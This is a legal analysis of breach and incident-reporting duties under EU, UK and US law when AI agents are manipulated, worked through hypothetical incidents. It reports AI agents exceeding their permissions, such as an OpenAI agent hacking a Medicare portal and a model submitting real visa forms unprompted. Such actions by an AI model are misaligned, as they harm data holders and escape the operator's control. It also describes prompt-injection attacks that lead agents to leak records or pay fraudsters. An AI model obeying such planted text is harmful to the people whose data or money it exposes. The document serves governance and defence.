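Suppose outsiders discover that an AI support agent will refund a $40 fee to anyone who claims, in the right words, that a service failed. The agent grants 80 false refunds a day. Each looks like ordinary customer service, and refunds that small don't need an employee's approval.

The loss is $3,200 a day. Over six months (182 days), that is 14,560 refunds totaling $582,400, and over a year the loss is about $1.17 million. The table applies each rule to a business that the rule covers, again at $1.20 to the euro.

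| Rule | Business | Severity test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Listed company with $500 million annual profit | Material to a reasonable shareholder | A year's loss is about 0.2 percent of profit |
| New York | Insurer | Material harm to normal operations | Operations continue as usual |
| US 36-hour rule | Bank | Material disruption of the business | No disruption |
| NIS2 implementing regulation | Large cloud provider | Loss above €500,000 | About €485,000 in six months |
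| DORA | Bank | Critical service affected and usually two thresholds crossed | Loss exceeds €100,000, but a second threshold is doubtful |

Under the EU's NIS2 implementing regulation, a company must treat incidents as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. At 100 refunds a day, the loss over six months would be about €607,000, and the cloud provider would have to report the refunds if they counted as incidents.

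DORA has a similar rule, under which most firms must check for recurring incidents every month. The bank's losses pass the €100,000 threshold after 38 days. The bank may also cross a second threshold, for incidents lasting longer than 24 hours. Each refund takes seconds, but the refunds last far longer than that if the bank treats them as one continuing incident.

The SEC originally proposed that companies disclose immaterial incidents once they became material in aggregate, but dropped the idea, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*. It instead widened the definition of an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences", such as several attackers exploiting the same weakness. All three rules therefore allow the refunds to be added up, but in this example the total is still too small to require disclosure under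 the SEC's rule.

A company may never add up the refunds its manipulated agent issued. They appear in its accounts as goodwill payments to thousands of customers, and the security team may not see them. To link them, someone has to notice that the same wording worked each time, which requires records of the conversations. A company that keeps only the refund amounts can't easily identify a common root cause, so it is less likely to discover that it has something to report.

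Dividing the loss among victims has a similar effect. If outsiders took $100,000 from each of 20 companies by deceiving the same brand of payments agent, the total would again be $2 million. Each loss would be below €500,000, so a company would meet the financial threshold only if the loss exceeded 5 percent of its turnover. Only the agent's supplier could see the pattern across companies.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the makers of agents

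Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. The duty does not apply to businesses that use the products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and on a severe incident within a month.

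Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, although most of the Act's other requirements apply only from December 2027. The duty also continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains.

The browser agent in Incident D is a product of this kind if its maker distributes it as software. The payments agent in Incident C is one if the company bought it as a software product, but not if it built the agent for its own use. The Act mostly does not cover services that exist only online, unless a product needs them to perform one of its functions, so a support chatbot on a company's own website would usually be exempt.

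### Whether susceptibility to prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this covers prompt injection, because an agent that may follow instructions hidden in a web page has a susceptibility that attackers can exploit. Security specialists already use "vulnerability" this way. MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses has an entry for failing to neutralise input to a language model, and Microsoft handled EchoLeak as a vulnerability in Copilot.

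There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading. Every leading model tested in the public hijacking competition was vulnerable to some degree, so on this reading every agent built on one of them contains a vulnerability when it goes on sale. From December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers, on the basis of a risk assessment, to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If a general susceptibility to prompt injection counted as one, manufacturers would struggle to sell any agent that reads outside text, which the EU's legislators probably did not intend.

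The reporting timetable also depends on the manufacturer being able to fix the problem, because the final report is due after a corrective measure becomes available. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. If a manufacturer reported its model's general susceptibility to it, the final report might never come due.

A narrower reading avoids most of these difficulties. That a model can be misled is a known limitation, much as people's gullibility is a known limitation of email, but a particular path from planted text to harm can be a flaw in a product. If the browser agent in Incident D sends private messages to an address from a web page without first asking its user, the vulnerability on this reading is the missing approval step, which the manufacturer can add.

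The narrow reading would give manufacturers some freedom to decide what counts as a separate flaw. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid reporting could attribute each attack to the model's general limitations. Regulators would have a good answer if they relied on the definition's literal wording, which includes a "susceptibility" and doesn't require that anyone be able to fix it.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. In July 2026, the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists the guidance's four main subjects as the Act's scope and open-source software, substantial modifications to products, support periods, and the Act's relationship with other EU laws. Prompt injection is not among them. The guidance is also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the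 Act.

### When attackers have actively exploited it

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only if attackers have actively exploited it. The test is whether there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, as paraphrased in *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?*, a guide by the vendor ScanDog.

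This test excludes most of what researchers have published about prompt injection. The Act's introductory text exempts vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing, so the thousands of successful attacks in the hijacking competition would not be reportable. EchoLeak would not be reportable either unless someone found a real victim.

Incident D would meet the test once the manufacturer had reliable evidence of it. A stranger planted the instruction, the agent ran on the woman's computer, and she never agreed to send him her messages. Her permission for the agent to use her accounts is irrelevant, because the Act refers to the attacker's use of the vulnerability.

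Incident C is less certain. If the outsider only lied about being a supplier, the manufacturer could argue that its product has no flaw and that the buyer should have checked the supplier's identity. That argument would be much weaker if the manufacturer had advertised that the agent could verify suppliers by itself.

The word "malicious" could also cause disputes. Alibaba Cloud admitted that it sent visiting AI agents prompts that sought local data, as one of its measures against abuse. If an agent had complied, its maker would have had evidence that someone had exploited a weakness without the owner's permission. It is much less clear whether a large company defending its own service is a malicious actor.

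Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, although manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems. A single complaint that an agent "sent my messages to a stranger" may not be reliable evidence of an attack, because agents also make such errors without an attacker. If the customer includes the web page with the planted instruction, the manufacturer has little reason to delay reporting.

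The duty to report severe incidents is less likely to apply. TechTarget describes these as events that compromise sensitive data or involve malicious code in a product. The Act's introductory text gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. An outsider could cause a similar incident by manipulating a manufacturer's coding agent into adding a hidden flaw to the next release. The manufacturer would have to report this within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, even if no customer had installed the release yet, because the incident could put malicious code on customers' systems.

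## Whether AI incident laws require a report

Some newer AI laws require companies to report serious incidents involving their systems. Most of their reporting tests don't depend on whether access was authorised, so a company gains little by arguing that its agent's login was valid. But these laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses, and most of the duties fall on the company that built the system or model, not on the deployer. The companies in Incidents A, B and C will therefore usually have nothing to report under them.

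### What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction is serious if it causes one of these harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
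- serious harm to property or the environment.

A manipulated agent easily meets the first part of the definition, which requires an incident or malfunction. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance lists unexpected behaviour, downtime and significant drops in accuracy as examples. The definition can also cover a support agent that works as designed but helps an impostor, because an "incident" doesn't have to be a malfunction.

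The harms are harder to assess because, as DLA Piper notes, the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. In Incident C, for example, it is unclear whether "serious harm to property" includes a loss of money, and the Act sets no minimum amount. An agent that deleted an electricity company's records could cut off supply for nine hours, but the disruption would not be irreversible if the company restored the records from a backup.

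Incident B fits best under the fundamental rights part of the definition. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the GDPR puts that protection into practice. This part of the definition doesn't include the word "serious" or set a minimum number of victims, so on a literal reading a single leaked record could be enough.

But it does require an infringement, and under the EU Court's ruling in the Bulgarian hacking case, a leak alone doesn't prove one. Someone would have to conclude that the company in Incident B had broken the GDPR, perhaps by letting an assistant that reads email from strangers access every customer record.

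### Which companies must report under Article 73

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act places the main duty to report on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Ordinary support agents, office assistants and payments agents are not listed as high-risk, so Incidents A to C fall outside Article 73 however much harm they cause.

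The result could be different if the assistant in Incident B screened job applications and a hidden instruction in a CV made it send 600 applicants' files to a stranger. Hiring is a high-risk use, and the leak may involve a GDPR infringement, so the provider may have to report it to the national authority that supervises AI products.

The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may submit an incomplete first report.

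Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A provider that responds to an attack by rewriting the agent's instructions could easily break this rule.

If an employer bought the screening agent, the supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first, and then the authorities. An employer that built the agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. In either case, the employer normally also has to report the leak under the GDPR within 72 hours.

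Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider of a listed high-risk system that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A bank that built its own credit-scoring agent might therefore not have to report a financial loss under the Act if DORA, the EU's resilience law for financial firms, counts as equivalent.

### When the duty applies after the 2026 changes

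The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for obligations on high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal to relax the GDPR's breach rules.

The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, delays the rules on classifying high-risk systems, and most of the obligations attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not include among the delayed parts, so Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

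The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems therefore takes effect before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The supplier of the screening agent could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027, because no system is legally high-risk yet. A regulator could reply that legislators could have delayed Article 73 too and chose not to. The supplier's argument seems stronger, since Article 73 depends on the classification, but reporting a serious leak anyway would be safer.

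Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission opened a consultation on a draft in September 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Before relying on the draft, a company should check whether the Commission has replaced it.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

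The AI Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not the model is part of a high-risk system. It could therefore cover an incident involving an ordinary office assistant, but the company that made the underlying model would have to report it.

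A voluntary code of practice adds specific reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Companies then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

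The code also sets a five-day reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that isn't in Article 3(49). The code's examples are cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The outsider in Incident B attacked the assistant by email and obtained customer data, so the incident could qualify if it was serious enough.

The model's maker could argue that the breach was in its customer's security and that 600 records are too few to count as serious. That argument is reasonable if only one company was affected, but it would be much less convincing if the same planted text had worked on hundreds of companies using the same model, because the model would then be the common weakness. Incident A fits the category poorly because the main failure was the deployer's lack of identity checks.

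The model's maker may also never learn what happened. The company in Incident B has the email and the records of what its assistant did, but the maker may see only a conversation among millions.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest AI models. Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

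A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

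A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to "those that actually result in harm". A near miss therefore usually doesn't count unless it involves a deceptive model.

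New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align it with California's law. The main difference in reporting is the deadline. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

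| Rule | Who reports | Harm required | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | One of the harms in Article 3(49) | 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Signatory that makes a model with systemic risk | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, except for some deceptive models | 15 days |
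| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Broadly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

### Incidents A to C under the state laws

The companies in Incidents A to C use AI agents but probably didn't train a frontier model themselves, so neither state law requires them to report. The laws do cover the company that made the model, but the harm is far too small to require a report. Changing 1,000 email addresses or leaking 600 records doesn't normally injure anyone, and the $2 million payment in Incident C is 0.2% of the $1 billion threshold.

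The state laws also don't combine losses from separate incidents. If outsiders deceived the same brand of payments agent at 501 companies and took $2 million from each, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 501 separate incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would remove the words "single incident" from the definition of catastrophic risk. That would make it easier to combine the losses, though few real frauds would reach $1 billion.

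California's category for deceptive models doesn't require a report either, because it applies only when a model deceives its developer. In Incidents A and C, an outsider deceives the agent. Even if a hijacked agent hides the attack from its user, as many did in the public hijacking competition, the category doesn't apply.

The Instagram takeovers are a useful test case because Meta both develops AI models and runs the support assistant that the attackers used. Even if Meta is a frontier developer and the assistant used one of its largest models, nothing suggests that the takeovers killed or injured anyone or came close to the financial threshold.

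New York will also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. A customer whose records leaked could report the leak, but would have to explain why it met the definition. The law gives private individuals no right to sue.

### Why US guidance on control incidents excludes prompt injection

AI incident rules also miss manipulated agents for reasons other than their harm thresholds. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

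This lower threshold would be useful in Incident B, but under a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed. An injection therefore can't be the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent in Incident B also switched off its monitoring without being told to by the planted text, that step could qualify as a control incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example that the definition does cover. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model, without instruction from anyone outside Anthropic, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications.

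The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. A manipulated agent is arguably both source and target, because the outsider attacks the agent and the agent then causes the harm. The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guidance quotes, includes violations of security policies and would cover most versions of Incident B. But the definition doesn't require a private company to report.

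Researchers have drawn a similar boundary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that these can be related to the incidents it covers. The exclusion is reasonable if breach laws cover those security incidents, but many don't cover cases where an agent pays a fraudster or leaks types of data the law doesn't list.

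The White House's AI task force takes a broader approach. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 it told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and that its remit includes breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions). A developer that learns of Incident B might be expected to report it, but the instruction is not a statute and does not bind deployers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as still needing clarification.

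### What the SAFE AI Act would change

Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released as a discussion draft on 2 December, is the most likely to affect a manipulated agent. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

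The 600 customers in Incident B are third parties, so they might be able to claim compensation from the model's developer. The same is true of the friends in Incident D, whose messages a browser agent sent to a stranger. The company in Incident C has a weaker claim because it lost its own money through an agent it chose to use, and a court might not regard it as a third party.

Much would depend on the word "unintended". Neither the developer nor the deployer wanted the assistant to send out customer records, but the person who wrote the hidden instruction did. If Congress followed the distinction in the federal guidance, a developer could argue that the model did what an outsider told it to. The customers would have a better case if the bill defined "unintended" as unintended by the developer.

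Liability would also not ensure that people learn their data has leaked. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says that the bill would require frontier labs to report incidents. The company in Incident B is not a frontier lab, so its customers could have a right to sue without being notified of the leak. Liability would give developers a stronger reason to require their business customers to report attacks to them, since the developers might have to pay for the damage.

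The bill is not law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress enacted it in January 2027, those measures would apply from mid-2028. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their own reporting rules or lower the thresholds.

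## Who must notify and when the deadline starts

Several businesses usually help run an AI agent, and they may learn about an incident at different times. In Incident B, where an office assistant emails 600 customers' records to a stranger, the company using the assistant may be the last to find out. Most breach laws still give that company the main duty to notify, and its deadline normally starts when it learns of the incident.

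### The parties to an agent incident

Suppose the company in Incident B sells walking holidays. The company is the deployer. It rents the assistant from an agent vendor, which sends each prompt to a model provider. The assistant reads the company's mail through a connected tool owned by an email host. The user is an employee who asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail.

In EU and UK law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The parties would usually have these roles:

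| Party | Role | Duty after Incident B |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday company | Controller | Notify the regulator, and the customers if the risk to them is high |
| Agent vendor | Processor | Tell the holiday company |
| Model provider | Processor working for the vendor | Tell the vendor, or the holiday company if the contracts say so |
| Email host | Processor | Tell the holiday company if it learns of the breach |
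| Employee | Part of the holiday company | Report it internally |

These roles depend on what each business does with the data, even if the contract labels the business differently. If the model provider also trained its own models on the customer records, it would be a controller for that use. The holiday company would still have to notify, because the records left through its own mailbox.

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay", however small the risk. The EDPB leaves the risk assessment to the controller. But an agent vendor may not recognise the breach, because its logs show an email with 600 records attached and the recipient could be the company's accountant. The vendor might realise what happened only when it finds the same planted text in another client's mail.

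US state laws similarly distinguish a business that owns data from one that holds it for someone else. In California and New York, the holder must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner then tells the affected residents. Maine has much the same rule for suppliers. These laws apply to holders that "maintain" data, and it is unclear whether a model provider does so if it deletes each prompt as soon as it has answered. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days has a much weaker argument that it does not maintain them.

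HIPAA, the health privacy law, gives a clinic's supplier up to 60 days to tell the clinic about a breach. The clinic's own 60 days to notify patients normally start when it is told, so a patient might wait 120 days. If the supplier is legally the clinic's agent, the clinic's period starts when the supplier discovers the breach.

### How contracts define a "security incident"

A contract can replace "without undue delay" with a fixed limit, such as 24 hours. It can also require notice where no breach law does. In Incident C, where a payments agent sends $2 million to a fake supplier, a contract may be the only thing that obliges the agent's vendor to tell its customer about similar frauds elsewhere.

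The vendor's contractual duty to notify the holiday company depends largely on how their contract defines a "security incident". If the definition covers only "unauthorised access to the vendor's systems", the vendor can argue that there was no incident because nobody entered its systems. In the EU, it would still have to notify the company as a processor, and a contract can't remove that duty. In the United States, a vendor that doesn't hold the data might have no duty to notify the company under such a contract.

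The holiday company would do better with a definition that covers any disclosure, alteration or loss of its data, or any payment, that it did not intend. That would cover Incidents A to C, but also every small mistake an agent makes, and a vendor could reasonably refuse to report all of those. One compromise is to require immediate notice when there is evidence of an outside instruction, and a monthly summary of other errors.

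The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises companies to reconsider their contracts' indemnities and notification duties in light of AI threats. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* suggests that if a company suspects its AI provider of compromising its systems, it should look for contractual ways to get more information or a security audit. The holiday company would need similar rights, because the vendor may hold the only record of what the assistant read.

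Contracts can also set earlier deadlines for the deployer. If the holiday company arranges trips for another firm's staff, its contract with that firm may require notice within 24 hours, well before its report to the regulator is due.

### When a company is aware of a breach

Under the GDPR, the 72 hours for notifying the regulator start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB interprets awareness as having "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip-off, the controller may investigate briefly before it counts as aware, but it must start investigating promptly.

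Whether a customer's complaint makes the company aware of a breach depends on the evidence she provides. If she forwards a file containing other people's records, the company has clear evidence and is aware at once. If she says only that a scammer knew about her holiday, the company has time to check, because the information could have come from her hotel.

Wyrick Robbins' *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines* warns that companies probably can't delay the start of the 72-hour period by first assessing how much harm the breach might do.

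The EDPB normally treats a controller as aware once its processor has informed it. But a 2020 Irish decision against Twitter shows that a processor's delay doesn't always excuse the controller. Twitter's Irish company was the controller, and its American parent was the processor. By 3 January 2019, the parent's lawyers had recognised that a bug exposing private tweets might be a personal data breach. Staff failed to follow the internal procedure, so the Irish company heard about it only on 7 January. It notified the regulator the next day.

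The regulator held that the Irish company should have known by 3 January, and fined it €450,000 for notifying late and keeping poor records. A company that buys an agent from an independent vendor has less control over the vendor's procedures than Twitter had over its own, so it may have a better excuse. It would still need to show that it had arranged for the vendor to report breaches quickly.

### Whether an agent's knowledge or an unread alert counts

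An agent may record its own mistake before any human notices. In the Varonis phishing test, the agent wrote in its reasoning trace that it had broken its instructions. If the holiday company's assistant wrote something similar at 09:01, a customer could argue that the company knew about the mistake from that minute.

The argument is weak. The law often treats what employees and agents learn at work as known to their employer, but those rules were written for people. *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine*, by the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, explains that a legal agent in Canada must consent to the role, have authority to affect the other party's legal position, and be under that party's control. AI agents don't clearly meet any of these conditions. CIPPIC also discusses Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares,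 but a company can be responsible for what its software does without knowing everything in its logs.

American courts have traditionally judged knowledge under the federal hacking law by what humans knew, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). A person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can still count as knowing it. That principle comes from liability law, not breach notification law, but a regulator would probably be unsympathetic to a company that switched off its alerts to avoid finding breaches.

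An unread alert is stronger evidence than a line in an agent's log, because the company set it up for someone to read. Whether it starts the deadline depends on the law:

- **HIPAA.** A clinic discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". An alert therefore counts if a careful clinic would have read it.
- **The FTC's Safeguards Rule.** A mortgage lender discovers an event when an employee, officer or other agent knows about it. The rule doesn't mention reasonable diligence, so the lender can argue that an unread alert doesn't count.
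- **California and New York.** The deadline depends on "discovery", which neither breach statute defines.
- **The GDPR.** Article 33 refers only to awareness, but the EDPB expects companies to have measures that detect breaches. A regulator could follow the Twitter decision and hold that the company should have known earlier, or treat the ignored alert as poor security.

HIPAA and the Safeguards Rule also exclude the knowledge of the "person committing the breach". Even if a court accepted that software could be a person with knowledge, a clinic could argue that this exclusion covers the assistant, because it sent the records.

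### A timeline for Incident B

Suppose 300 of the holiday company's 600 customers live in Ireland, 100 in the UK, 120 in California and 80 in New York. The records include medical conditions, which the guides need to know about. All times are in GMT.

- **Monday 2 November 2026, 09:00.** The assistant reads the planted instruction and emails the records to the stranger.
- **Monday 2 November, 09:05.** The mail system sends an alert about an unusually large attachment to an inbox that nobody checks.
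- **Monday 9 November, 10:00.** A customer in Dublin complains that a caller knew about her heart condition and her travel dates, and asked her to pay a deposit again. The company starts to investigate.
- **Tuesday 10 November, 15:00.** An investigator finds the planted email and the tool call that sent the records, which confirms the breach.

The table shows the notification deadline for each possible starting point. HIPAA doesn't cover the holiday company, so the final column shows the deadlines that would apply if a clinic had the same incident.

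| Starting point | EU and UK regulators, 72 hours | California and New York residents, 30 days | A clinic's patients, 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 November, 09:05 | 2 December | 1 January 2027 |
| Complaint | 12 November, 10:00 | 9 December | 8 January 2027 |
| Confirmation | 13 November, 15:00 | 10 December | 9 January 2027 |

For the EU and UK regulators, the deadline probably runs from the confirmation, because the complaint could have had another explanation and the company resolved the question in 29 hours. Reporting by Thursday morning would still be safer. The first report can be incomplete, and reporting by then would avoid any dispute over whether the complaint made the company aware.

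The unread alert is a bigger problem, because if the regulator decides that the company should have acted on it, the deadline passed four days before the customer complained. Article 33 still lets the company notify late if it gives its reasons. The alert is also a likely starting point for the clinic's deadline because of the reasonable diligence test, so the clinic should aim to notify by 1 January.

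The GDPR requires the company to tell customers without undue delay when the risk to them is high, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours. The risk is high here because the records include health data and someone is already using them for fraud. The company should warn its 400 Irish and British customers on 10 or 11 November. California and New York would allow it to wait until December to tell the other 200, but those customers are in just as much danger. It must also notify New York's attorney general and other state agencies. It doesn't have to notify California's attorney general, because only 120 Californians are affected.

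Other businesses would have different deadlines. A mortgage lender that confirmed the breach on 10 November would have until 10 December to report it to the FTC. An energy company in the EU that considered the incident significant under the NIS2 Directive would have to send an early warning by 15:00 on 11 November. If a company listed in the United States decided on 12 November that the incident was material, it would have to disclose it by 18 November.

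The agent vendor's delay could matter more to customers than any of these differences. The vendor might, for example, have found the same planted text in another client's mail on 4 November and realised that the holiday company had been attacked too. If it had told the company that day, the company could have warned the customer in Dublin before the scammer called her.

### Incident D, where a private person runs the agent

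In Incident D, a woman's browser agent reads a planted instruction and sends her messages to a stranger, including those her friends wrote to her. The GDPR doesn't require her to tell a regulator or her friends, because it exempts household activities and its introductory text lists correspondence as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In Lindqvist (2003), it did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who published information about her colleagues on a website. In Ryneš (2014), it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The woman's case is different because she never chose to share the messages outside her circle. But if she also used the mailbox for freelance work, she would be the controller of her clients' data and might have to report the loss of their emails.

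The GDPR still applies to businesses that provide the means for household activities. If the browser agent sends her messages to its provider's servers, the provider's duty depends on its role:

- If it is a controller, perhaps because it decides how long to keep the messages and what else to use them for, it may have to notify the regulator. It may also have to tell the friends if the risk to them is high.
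- If it only processes the messages on her instructions, it has to tell her. She can then keep the news to herself.

A provider would have an obvious reason to prefer the second description. It could also argue, like a company that blames a model's mistake, that the leak was not a breach of its security. Even a provider willing to notify the friends may have no way to contact them, because they aren't its customers.

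The messaging service is less likely to give notice, because in Incident D the stranger never logs in and the service sees only the woman's own agent reading her messages. Still, a valid login doesn't always excuse the service that accepts it. The EDPB considers a bank to have had a breach when an attacker gets into customers' accounts by trying one simple password on many user IDs.

If the agent runs entirely on the user's own computer, there may be no provider to notify anyone. CIPPIC describes people running OpenClaw agents with access to their files and passwords, as well as tools that let people run language models at home. According to CIPPIC, the security firm Straiker showed that a direct message to an OpenClaw agent could make it hand over login data for WhatsApp, Slack and other services. Researchers also found 506 posts containing hidden instructions in the first 72 hours of Moltbook,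 a social network for these agents.

If an agent like this leaked the messages, nobody would have to notify the friends under the GDPR, because the woman would be exempt and the software's developers would never have handled the messages.

American law gives the friends little more protection. State breach laws apply to businesses and other organisations, not to a private person reading her mail, and California, New York and Maine don't list ordinary messages as protected data. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must inform the affected users of its product. That would help the woman but not her friends, who don't use the product.

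### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. No outsider is reported to have manipulated the agent. OpenAI could discover the breach from its own records because it ran the agent, but breach laws would normally require Services Australia to report it, as the holder of the data.

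Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | An internal agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one agency, then hacks the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent runs |
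| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI therefore sent the email at least 29 days after documenting the incident and 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords.

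The agency's unread email raises the same question as the alert in Incident B. The email sat in the inbox for 35 and a half hours, almost half of the 72 hours that the GDPR would allow. Under the EDPB's approach, the agency would probably not have been aware until it checked the claim, because anyone can send a security tip to a public inbox. But the short investigation should start promptly, and a regulator might ask why an agency with a round-the-clock security centre checked the inbox only once a day.

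It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. Its records of the agent's run existed from 19 June, but its staff may not have examined them until the review, which covered billions of runs. If a 72-hour deadline had started on 12 August, it would have expired 26 days before OpenAI wrote to the agency. In a separate case, iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) cited sources who said OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had hacked a company.

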